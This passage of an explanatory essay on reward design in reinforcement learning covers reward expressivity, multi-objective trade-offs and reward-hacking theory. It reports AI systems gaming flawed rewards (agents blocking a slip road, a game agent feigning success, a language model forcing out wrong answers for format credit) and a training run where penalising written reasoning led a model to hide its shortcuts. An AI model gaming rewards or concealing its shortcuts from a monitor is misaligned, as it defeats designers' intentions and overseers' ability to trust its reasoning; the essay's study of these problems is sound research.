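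His main clue is the distinction in *Reward Function Design* between behaviourist and non-behaviourist rewards. A behaviourist reward depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the world, which are visible from outside. Rewards based on heart rate, steps, contact and height are all behaviourist, as are nearly all the rewards researchers use. A non-behaviourist reward depends at least partly on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards are an existing example in AI.

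The difference matters most when nobody is watching, because a behaviourist reward can punish a lie only if something detects it. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point but loses it 20 if someone finds out, which happens 2% of the time. The lie is then worth 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 points on average. A penalty above 50 would make that average negative, but an agent that can tell when it won't be caught would still gain by lying at those times. A reward that responded to the intention to deceive could discourage those lies too.

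Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a brain might produce such rewards. Evolution could build a detector that gives a negative reward when a large spider is in view. It could not build one that detects when a person has good reason to think a spider is nearby but out of sight, because that depends on everything the person has learned. If the first detector were the only source of punishment, people would learn that a hidden spider is harmless, and closing their eyes would make them feel better.

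He suggests that the brain solves this with a predictor that sits between the detector and the reward:

1. The detector responds to a visible spider, and the predictor learns which thoughts go with that response.
2. The person later thinks about a hidden spider, which involves many of the same thoughts.
3. The predictor responds, and the person gets a real negative reward.
4. The rest of the brain learns to avoid hidden spiders as well as visible ones.

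Compassion might work in a similar way. Simple detectors for faces and voices would train a predictor when other people are present, so that believing a friend is suffering feels bad even if the friend is far away. Byrnes adds that this predictor must stop learning when nobody is there, or it would gradually learn that the suffering of absent friends doesn't matter. He explains pride as a small reward people get from imagining how their friends would see them, which can make them want to behave well even when they gain nothing else.

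An AI version would need software that reads some of the agent's internal states and feeds them into the reward. The agent could then get more reward by changing its thoughts instead of its behaviour. One commenter on the April essay worried that an AI would learn to think in a form that doesn't trigger the penalty. Byrnes concedes people do something like this when they shut out others whose suffering has become too much to bear, but he believes the human brain keeps the problem within limits.

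Even then, someone would have to decide how strong each drive should be. Byrnes notes that people with a very weak or very strong version of almost any drive tend to suffer for it, and he expects finding good settings for an AI to take trial and error. He and Silver therefore agree that the weights need tuning, but they disagree about whether any setting of weights on real-world signals would be safe.

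### What the evidence from brains supports

Experiments support parts of this account. Since the 1990s, recordings from monkeys have shown that many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Algorithms that learn value functions use the same kind of difference. But Byrnes says that describing the brain as a reinforcement learner is controversial, and that much depends on how broadly one defines the term. The predictor for compassion and its pauses in learning are his own hypotheses, which he says still need evidence from studies of brain wiring and other experiments.

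It is also uncertain how much of human kindness comes from innate rewards. A commenter on the April essay argued that most human learning is imitation, and that evolution and culture supplied the rest before anyone was born. Byrnes replied that people imitate those they admire because they want to, so imitation depends on reward. Even if he is right, kind people show only that such rewards can produce kindness in human brains, at human levels of ability, after a human upbringing. These rewards can also fail. Byrnes estimates that a few per cent of people lack the usual social drives, and he cites video games and social media as ways people exploit their own rewards.

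### One reward for singing and another for practising

Byrnes had earlier used birdsong to argue, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), that different parts of a brain may need different rewards. He was replying to a paper in which Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence.

A young bird has to learn to sing well, and it also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food. Suppose the bird's brain can score its song from 0 to 1, a beginner scores 0.2, and foraging is worth 0.5:

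| Reward for singing | What a beginner gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The song's score | 0.2 | The bird forages and never learns to sing |
| 1 minus the score | 0.8 | The bird practises but learns to sing badly |
| The improvement in the score | Close to 0 if progress is slow | The bird gives up |

Byrnes's solution is to split the reward. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets the song's score, so it learns to sing better. The part that chooses between activities gets 1 minus the score, so it favours practice while the song is poor. With these numbers, the bird practises until its score reaches 0.5 and then goes to find food.

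Real songbirds seem to have at least half of this arrangement. Gadagkar and colleagues reported in 2016 that some dopamine neurons in zebra finches signal whether a note came out better or worse than the bird expected, and that these neurons connect to a brain area involved in learning songs.

Splitting the reward creates a conflict, because the two parts are now rewarded for different things. If the part that chooses activities could interfere with the voice, it would get more reward by keeping the song bad. A single reward for attracting a mate would avoid this conflict, and a bird that could foresee everything would practise to earn it. But a real bird would have to wait months to find out whether its practice had helped.

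## What a single combined reward can and cannot express

The songbird was part of Byrnes's answer to *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues. The paper proposes that a single reward will produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. The program AlphaZero got a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before the end of the game, yet it discovered new openings in Go. On this view, a designer doesn't need a primitive for every ability.

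Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about what an agent learns to do, not whether it pursues the designer's intended goal. They suggest that very different rewards could produce similar abilities, so the hypothesis could be true of a highly capable agent with the wrong goal. The paper also says briefly that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and this claim matters more to a designer. Whether it is right depends on what the reward can be based on.

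### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of rewards. These are preferences over histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

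| Axiom | In plain words | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | You can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good | Refusing to say how a patient's comfort compares with their privacy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring fast to quiet, quiet to cheap, and cheap to fast |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third option doesn't change which is better | A limit on average energy use |
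| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of injury, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Pick up the cube, then put it in the tray" |

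An energy limit can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot may use at most 1 unit of energy a day on average. The slow plan delivers 1 parcel a day for 1 unit. The fast plan delivers 3 parcels for 2 units, which is over the limit, so the slow plan is better. Now suppose a coin flip keeps the robot at home on half of all days. The slow plan then averages 0.5 parcels for 0.5 units, and the fast plan averages 1.5 parcels for 1 unit. The fast plan is now within the limit and delivers more, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem may not cover tasks with constraints on averages. An average energy budget is an ordinary engineering requirement, so a reasonable goal can break an axiom.

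The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a score for every complete history. The reward for a step could then be the rise in that score, but calculating it might require the whole history. The fifth axiom removes this need. The cube task violates it because the value of one step depends on an earlier one. If the arm never picked the cube up, a history in which the cube ends up in the tray and one in which it stays on the table are both failures and equally good. If the arm picks the cube up first, only the history that leaves it on the table is a failure. The earlier step has changed the difference in value from zero to a positive number, but the axiom allows it only to multiply that difference, and any multiple of zero is zero.

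Experts can disagree about whether a given practice breaks the axioms. Entropy-regularised learning, which rewards some randomness in the agent's own choices, need not violate the independence axiom, although it seems to. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that the two are compatible if the axiom covers only randomness in the environment and not the agent's own.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

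Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. So what a reward can express depends on how detailed the preferences are. A designer who wants one particular deterministic policy can always express it by giving a reward of 1 for every action that policy would take and 0 for any other, but must already have the policy to write this reward.

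Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore consider three richer kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than the rest
- an ordering of policies from better to worse
- an ordering of trajectories, such as preferring to reach the goal within thirty steps but also accepting a nearer subgoal within twenty.

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Imagine an agent that moves back and forth between two rooms and plays a high or a low note in each. It doesn't matter which room gets the high note, as long as the notes differ. Let x be the discounted total the agent earns in the first room and y the total in the second, with a subscript for the note. The returns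 of the two acceptable policies then add up to

(x_high + y_low) + (x_low + y_high) = (x_high + y_high) + (x_low + y_low)

The right-hand side is the sum for the two unacceptable policies. Since the sums are equal, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies beat the unacceptable ones. Similarly, rewards can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the reward for a step to the left can't depend on which way the agent moved before.

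Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often the agent will take each action in each state, counting later visits for less.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so every comparison between policies is linear. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and their neighbours to fall short of it by at least ε.
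4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does so.

Checking only the neighbours saves a lot of work. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbours. However, the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, which the designer of a real robot rarely has. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

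They ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The counterexamples therefore aren't rare, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the results don't show how often designers run into the problem.

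### A balanced outcome that no weights select

Some compromises can never maximise a weighted sum of rewards, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. Suppose a care robot has an hour to spend on two patients. It can give the whole hour to the first patient, scoring (1, 0), or to the second, scoring (0, 1). If it divides its time evenly, walking between the rooms takes a fifth of the hour, and the scores are (0.4, 0.4).

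| Weights | First patient only | Second patient only | Divided time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

No other non-negative weights make dividing the time the best choice, although everything ties if both are zero. Dividing the time earns 0.4 of the sum of the weights, while caring only for the patient with the larger weight earns at least half of it. A designer who wants both patients to get some care therefore cannot achieve this by adjusting the weights. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept that a single reward can represent a weighted combination, but note that some good compromises are not optimal under any weights.

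There is an important exception when the robot can randomise. If it flips a coin each hour to choose a patient, each patient gets 0.5 on average, which is better than 0.4. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when policies can randomise and only average discounted returns matter, every efficient trade-off is optimal under some set of weights. But the coin flip still leaves one patient without care every hour. Even if only the average matters, equal weights give the coin flip the same score as always caring for the first patient, so training could settle on either.

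Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved more generally that if a rule ranks all policies by their average returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the lowest return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, giving one reward strict priority over another, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another. They require the whole ranking to match because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. A designer who needs only the best policy to be right may still be able to use a weighted sum.

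Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total. If the function is a square root, the guaranteed reward is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the value of each gain then depends on what the agent already has, since going from 0 to 5 adds 2.24 and going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93. A Markov reward can't depend on the running total unless the state includes it. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce a curved function of another reward's return over all possible trajectories.

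This seems to contradict the remark in *Reward is enough* about attitudes to risk, but the two papers define reward differently. Silver and colleagues let the environment calculate the reward from everything that has happened so far. A single number can then express caution if somebody builds the running total into the calculation.

The third kind of task that Skalse and Abate studied concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". For a robot arm, a similar rule is never to push the cube out of reach. In any one environment, a designer can list the positions from which the arm can't recover the cube and penalise them. But no single reward expresses the rule in every environment, because a position out of reach for one arm may be within reach for a longer one.

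### Remedies and the choices they leave

The most direct way to make a reward depend on the past is to add memory to the state, as reward machines do. If the musical agent remembers its last note, it can earn 1 for playing a different one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total of reward to the state, so an agent can pursue goals that depend on how much it has already collected. The designer still has to choose what the agent should remember. Replacing the reward with a temporal logic can also make some goals impossible to express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a common temporal logic can express the two-note ordering, but not some orderings that a Markov reward can.

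For the care robot, the designer could replace the weighted sum with a non-linear rule, such as maximising the lower of the two scores. The result depends on whether the software takes averages before or after it applies the rule:

| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each hour's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| First patient only | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | **0.5** | 0 |
| Divided time | 0.4 | **0.4** |

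The first version is fair to the patients over many hours, and the second is fair within each hour. Neither is correct for every purpose. A designer who asks only for the worst-off patient to do as well as possible has not said which version they want.

Another non-linear rule, named after the mathematician Chebyshev, measures how far each score falls below an ideal and minimises the largest shortfall. With an ideal of 1 for each patient, the largest shortfall is 0.6 if the agent divides its time and 1 if it helps only one patient, so the rule prefers dividing the time. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, a smoothed version of this rule was the most reliable when weighted sums missed good compromises. But the agent doesn't know the ideal scores in advance, so the researchers had to estimate them during training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025)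 notes that the ordinary Chebyshev rule is not guaranteed to reach an efficient policy. This may be part of why weighted sums are still by far the most popular choice, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

A designer can also put the objectives in strict order of priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom for one unsafe outcome, so that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. They prove that two numbers are then enough to represent these preferences. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and uses the expected reward only to break ties. There is still a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point, which constraints on averages don't guarantee.

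But exact ties are rare. If one plan is safe with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.998999, the agent must choose the first, however much more useful the second is. Under this rule, a robot arm that works near people might do best by never moving. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon. Some earlier algorithms allow a little slack in the first objective, but the designer then has to choose how much.

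Vamplew and colleagues would keep the rewards separate and give the agent the whole list. They argue that this is the more general approach, because a single reward is a list with one entry. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, much as successor features allow. They point out that animals have separate drives too, such as pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. When no option is best on every reward, however, somebody still has to supply a rule for choosing among the options.

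### When a simplified reward is safe to optimise

Even when one reward could express everything the designer wants, the designer will usually write something simpler. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is safe. They call two rewards hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher expected return on one reward never lowers the expected return on the other. Two policies can still have equal expected returns on one reward and different expected returns on the other.

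Skalse and colleagues proved that, for the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best and worst policies, and both are scaled so that the best scores 1 and the worst 0. If the two rewards don't rank every policy identically, some policy gets different scores, say 0.6 under the true reward and 0.4 under the proxy. A policy that flips a fair coin, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, scores 0.5 under both. It is worse than the first policy under the true reward but better under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. A geometric argument extends the result to policies without memory.

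The theorem also applies to sets containing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But for any reward on a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. Cases where they do are rare and easy to exclude.

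Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot. The true reward gives 1 each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the designer drops the kitchen. If the robot simply cleans some rooms and not others, this is safe. Any improvement in the simplified reward is worth at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen costs at most 1. If the designer drops the bedroom as well, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which is a mistake. And if the robot can act at random, dropping the kitchen alone is enough to cause trouble:

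| Policy | Reward without the kitchen | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and half the time the attic too | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This suggests that a designer can safely drop a term from any weighted sum if the most that term can change the total is no larger than the smallest difference the other terms can make. With random policies, that smallest difference can be as close to zero as you like, so only a term that doesn't affect the ranking is safe to drop. If a designer leaves out a penalty for pressing hard on a patient's arm, a tiny gain in speed could justify a large increase in force.

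*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that plan using a learned model of the world. Even if the reward is correct, errors in the model can reverse the ranking of two policies, making the worse one look better. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and there is no general guarantee that small sets avoid them. The risk is lower over short horizons, and the paper calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than a chosen size becomes possible.

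### Which limits matter in practice

The theorem about unhackable rewards shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and others, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than a reference policy. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, but it depends on having a sensible reference policy.

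Designers can also count reversals instead of trying to rule them out. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models to search for information. It scores each answer between 0 and 1 and adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding useful documents, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. But an answer that scores 0.5 and earns the full bonus totals 0.75, which beats an answer that scores 0.6 and earns no bonus. The researchers chose the size of the bonus by trying several values on 3,840 saved attempts and checking how often each value reversed the order of two answers. This test takes little computation, but it covers only behaviour the model has already shown.

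Many useful tasks are well within what a Markov reward can express. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that, with hand-written Markov rewards, a standard learning algorithm reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of 50 robot manipulation tasks. These tasks mostly ask whether an object ends up in the right place, which the current state shows. The rewards contain little information about avoiding obstacles, so we can infer little from the success rates about how the arm behaves along the way.

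Designers probably meet the limits on memory most often, since any task whose steps have an order can run into them, but these limits are also the easiest to fix. The limits on expressing risk, constraints and what an agent could do matter most when one reward has to work in many environments. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a simpler single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

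To test whether expressiveness is the problem in a given task, researchers could search widely for the best single Markov reward, then compare its agent with one that has extra memory or separate rewards. Both agents would need the same task metric and the same amount of training. If wider searches closed the gap, the problem would be the weights. If the gap remained, that would be good evidence that the single reward could not express the task. To test for unhackability, researchers can save policies throughout training and score each one on both the proxy and the task metric, as some experiments with deliberately flawed rewards have done. If the proxy score keeps rising while the task metric falls, the policies show the reversals that the theorem predicts.

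## Whether stronger optimisation widens the gap between reward and intention

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published a test of this kind in 2022. They wrote deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on both the flawed reward and the true one. Three of the tasks were the traffic, pandemic and insulin problems that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to test reward repair, and the fourth was the Atari game Riverraid. To see how the results depend on the agent's ability, Pan and colleagues varied the size of its neural network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained.

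The traffic task illustrates the kinds of reward flaw examined in the study. A reward can weight its terms wrongly, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too lightly. It can measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of average journey time. It can also cover too little, for example by measuring speed on only one stretch of road.

More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. When the reward was average speed, agents with small networks merged sensibly, but agents with larger networks learned to block the slip road. These made-up numbers, for 40 cars on the motorway and five on the slip road, show why that pays:

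| | Merge | Block the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the motorway | 15 metres per second | 25 metres per second |
| Average speed of all 45 cars | 15 | 22.2 |
| Time to travel a kilometre | 67 seconds for everyone | 40 seconds for 40 cars, while five never arrive |

Pan and colleagues also found that behaviour can change abruptly once an agent passes some level of ability. Extending the example shows how this could happen even if skill grows smoothly. Suppose an attempted blockade succeeds with probability q, and a failed one slows everyone to 10 metres per second. Attempting it gives an average speed of 22.2q + 10(1 − q), which is better than merging only if q is above 0.41. An agent whose skill rises from 0.2 to 0.4 will keep merging, and may get better at it. At 0.42, it does better by attempting the blockade. A developer who tested the agent at 0.4 would have seen performance improve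 and had no warning of the switch.

For this reason, Pan and colleagues proposed research on detecting policies that behave abnormally, and offered some simple detectors as a starting point. They chose the flaws themselves, and not every flaw led to a collapse, so their results don't show that ability always does harm. But they do show that ordinary training can find harmful changes of policy, whereas the theorem on unhackable rewards proves only that such changes exist.

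A wider gap between proxy and true reward leaves the designer worse off only if the true reward falls. If a more capable agent earns 10 more points of proxy reward and 2 more of true reward, the gap has grown, but the designer is still better off. In the traffic example, the true reward fell, so the designer would have been better off with the less capable agent.

### Why ability finds the flaws

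A learner searches for behaviour with a high reward, so it tends towards anything the reward overvalues. If the reward undervalues some harmless behaviour, the learner usually does something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most examples in a well-known list of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. A more capable learner can reach more kinds of behaviour, including more that the reward overvalues.

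If the reward is exactly what the designer wants, the same ability is useful. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which broke the conventions of Go and helped win the game. AlphaGo was trained to win, which was what its designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues argue that such creativity and the exploitation of bad rewards come from the same optimisation process, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

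Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. They conclude that large models trained on internet data haven't solved the old problems and can make them worse. The accounts show that such failures still happen in modern systems. But they were chosen for being surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the accounts can't show whether failures become more common as models improve.

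### Wrong answers in the right format

The training reward for a language model often combines terms for correctness, format, length and safety with scores on a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Some of these are much easier to satisfy than others. For example, a model can learn to put its answer in the required place long before it can answer a difficult question.

*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in a model trained to answer difficult medical questions by searching the web. A typical question takes more than twenty searches and page visits, and the model can reach its text limit before it finds the answer. When the researchers added a score for format to the score for correctness, the format score rose steadily throughout training, while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend.

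Lin and colleagues explain that the model learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room, because even a wrong answer could earn the format reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.1. Partway through a search, the model can guess, with almost no chance of being right, and get 0.1. Or it can keep searching, with probability p of finding the answer in time, and get nothing if it fails. The expected reward for searching is 1.1p, so guessing earns more on average whenever p is below about 9%. For a model that is still learning to search, p will be below that threshold on many hard questions.

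The researchers then changed the reward so that format counted only for correct answers:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right format | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong format | 0.8 | 0 |

In this kind of rule, called gating, one term counts only if another condition is met. A hopeless guess now earns nothing, so the model does better to keep searching as long as it has any chance of success. Good formatting still adds 0.2 to the reward for a correct answer. With this reward, the correctness and format scores rose together.

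### Why a smaller weight may not help

A designer might expect to solve the problem by giving format a smaller weight. But Lin and colleagues report that format took over even though it was only a small part of the total reward. The formula in their training algorithm suggests one reason. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

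Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely. Suppose format is again worth 0.1:

| Eight attempts at one question | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and four wrong, all in the wrong format | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| All wrong, four of them in the right format | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1 and −1 |

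When every answer is wrong, the format term influences the model as strongly as correctness does in the first group. Lowering its weight to 0.01 would make no difference, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A small weight limits the influence of format only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

Gating removes this effect but makes the reward sparse again, like the robot rewards that require several conditions at once. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by removing questions that were too easy or too hard, and by first training the model on successful examples.

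The benefit of the whole reinforcement learning stage was modest. Accuracy on the researchers' own medical benchmark rose from 52.2% to 55.7%, or about five more correct answers out of 140. On a separate set of Chinese search questions, the average number of steps the model took to reach a correct answer fell from 28 to 24.

Lin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest signal in a reward, but their evidence, a single comparison of training curves, is too limited to show this. Their result does fit what Cheng and colleagues found in mathematics, where training on an equally weighted average of correctness and easier terms made the model less accurate.

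### What a gate depends on

Gating works only as well as the test it depends on. In QuarkMedSearch, another language model judges whether each new answer is correct, which is fairly easy because every question has one short answer that the researchers checked in advance. A long report on a medical topic is harder to judge because there is usually no single correct answer to compare it with.

A rubric can include a gate for such cases. When Lin and colleagues selected long examples for the earlier stage of training, they scored them on planning, tool use, how well they combined information, and factual accuracy, and any factual error reduced the score to zero. If a developer used a rubric like this as a training reward, good organisation could no longer make up for a false claim in a report. But whoever applies the rubric has to notice the false claim, and a stronger model might learn to make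 mistakes that are harder to notice.

A penalty can also apply to the wrong quantity. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reports, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while language about them fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, whereas mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty.

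### Comparing automated designers

People designed all of these rewards. An automated designer such as Eureka adds a second level of optimisation, because it searches for rewards while each agent searches for behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark for comparing such systems. It rebuilds 14 published methods and describes them all as versions of the loop that Eureka uses.

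The comparison covered six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks, which involved moving objects with a robot arm, controlling simple simulated bodies, caring for a patient, and making a humanoid walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth trained four.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards instead of revising only the current best one, did best overall. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the later rounds mostly retuned the weights of existing terms.

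The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

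Many of the other choices were the researchers' own ideas. Some plausible ideas, such as trying many rewards at first and fewer later, made little difference when the total number of training runs stayed the same.

A small search over design choices was more productive. The researchers started from Lee and colleagues' method, which judges policies from video, and tried 24 configurations on four robot arm tasks. The best one beat the original by 0.21 in task success, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made a second version that ranked rewards using the benchmark's own signal. The two versions took the top two places in the overall ranking, and kept them when the tasks used for development were left out. This suggests that automated designers can still become considerably better at raising scores with little effort.

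### Do the rewards get closer to the benchmark's own?

The researchers tested whether repeated revision brings a reward closer to a correct definition of the task. They compared the best reward from each round with the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model hadn't seen. To do this, they used a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 for rewards that favour the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated rewards.

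On the ten robot arm tasks, the distance from the reference was about 0.2 to 0.3, so the language model's rewards were already much closer to it than random ones. But revision did not bring them closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On the tasks with simple simulated bodies, one of the four methods moved closer to the reference, two moved away and one stayed about the same. A reward's distance from the reference also barely predicted how well its policy scored.

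This means that a rising score is no evidence that a search is converging on the right definition of the task, but not that the rewards were drifting away from what people want. Singh and colleagues had already found that the best reward to learn from need not resemble the measure of success, and the reference rewards have flaws of their own.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips. They rated how fully each policy had completed its task and, for most of the clips, how natural the behaviour looked. Their ratings of completion agreed with the benchmark score much better on some tasks than on others:

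| Tasks | Correlation with benchmark score | Average score from the benchmark | Average rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Patient care | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two rows seem to have different explanations. In the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, probably because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. In the humanoid tasks, they were stricter than the benchmark, which gave credit for staying upright and moving forward even when the raters didn't think the humanoid was walking.

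All nine of the high-scoring humanoid policies looked unnatural, and two hand-written policies scored about as well, one of them by hopping backwards. The reference reward for walking multiplies its terms for posture, speed and effort. This gating means a humanoid that falls over can't make up for it with speed, much as a wrong answer can't earn a format reward in QuarkMedSearch. But gating doesn't constrain behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, and this reward has no terms for facing forwards or taking normal steps.

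A quantity can cause problems even when it is measured. The reference reward includes a term for contact force, yet the policy pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure of patients' likely preferences, so a designer who looked at both numbers would have had a warning.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

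The two raters didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. The correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion and only 0.54 for naturalness. They were much more certain about the humanoids, giving the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. Other people probably wouldn't have called those movements natural either, though a larger group might disagree about the less extreme cases.

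Strange behaviour was also less common outside the humanoid tasks. Of the 75 clips in which the raters thought the robot had largely completed its task, 11 looked very unnatural, so most of the visible successes looked reasonably normal.

The study doesn't show that the gap grows as the designer improves. The researchers hypothesise that it will, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective or the feedback. However, they used the same model to write every reward, and they didn't test whether the ratings fell as the methods got better at raising scores. None of the methods, including the two new ones, produced behaviour that was consistently successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

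### Whether better feedback closes the gap

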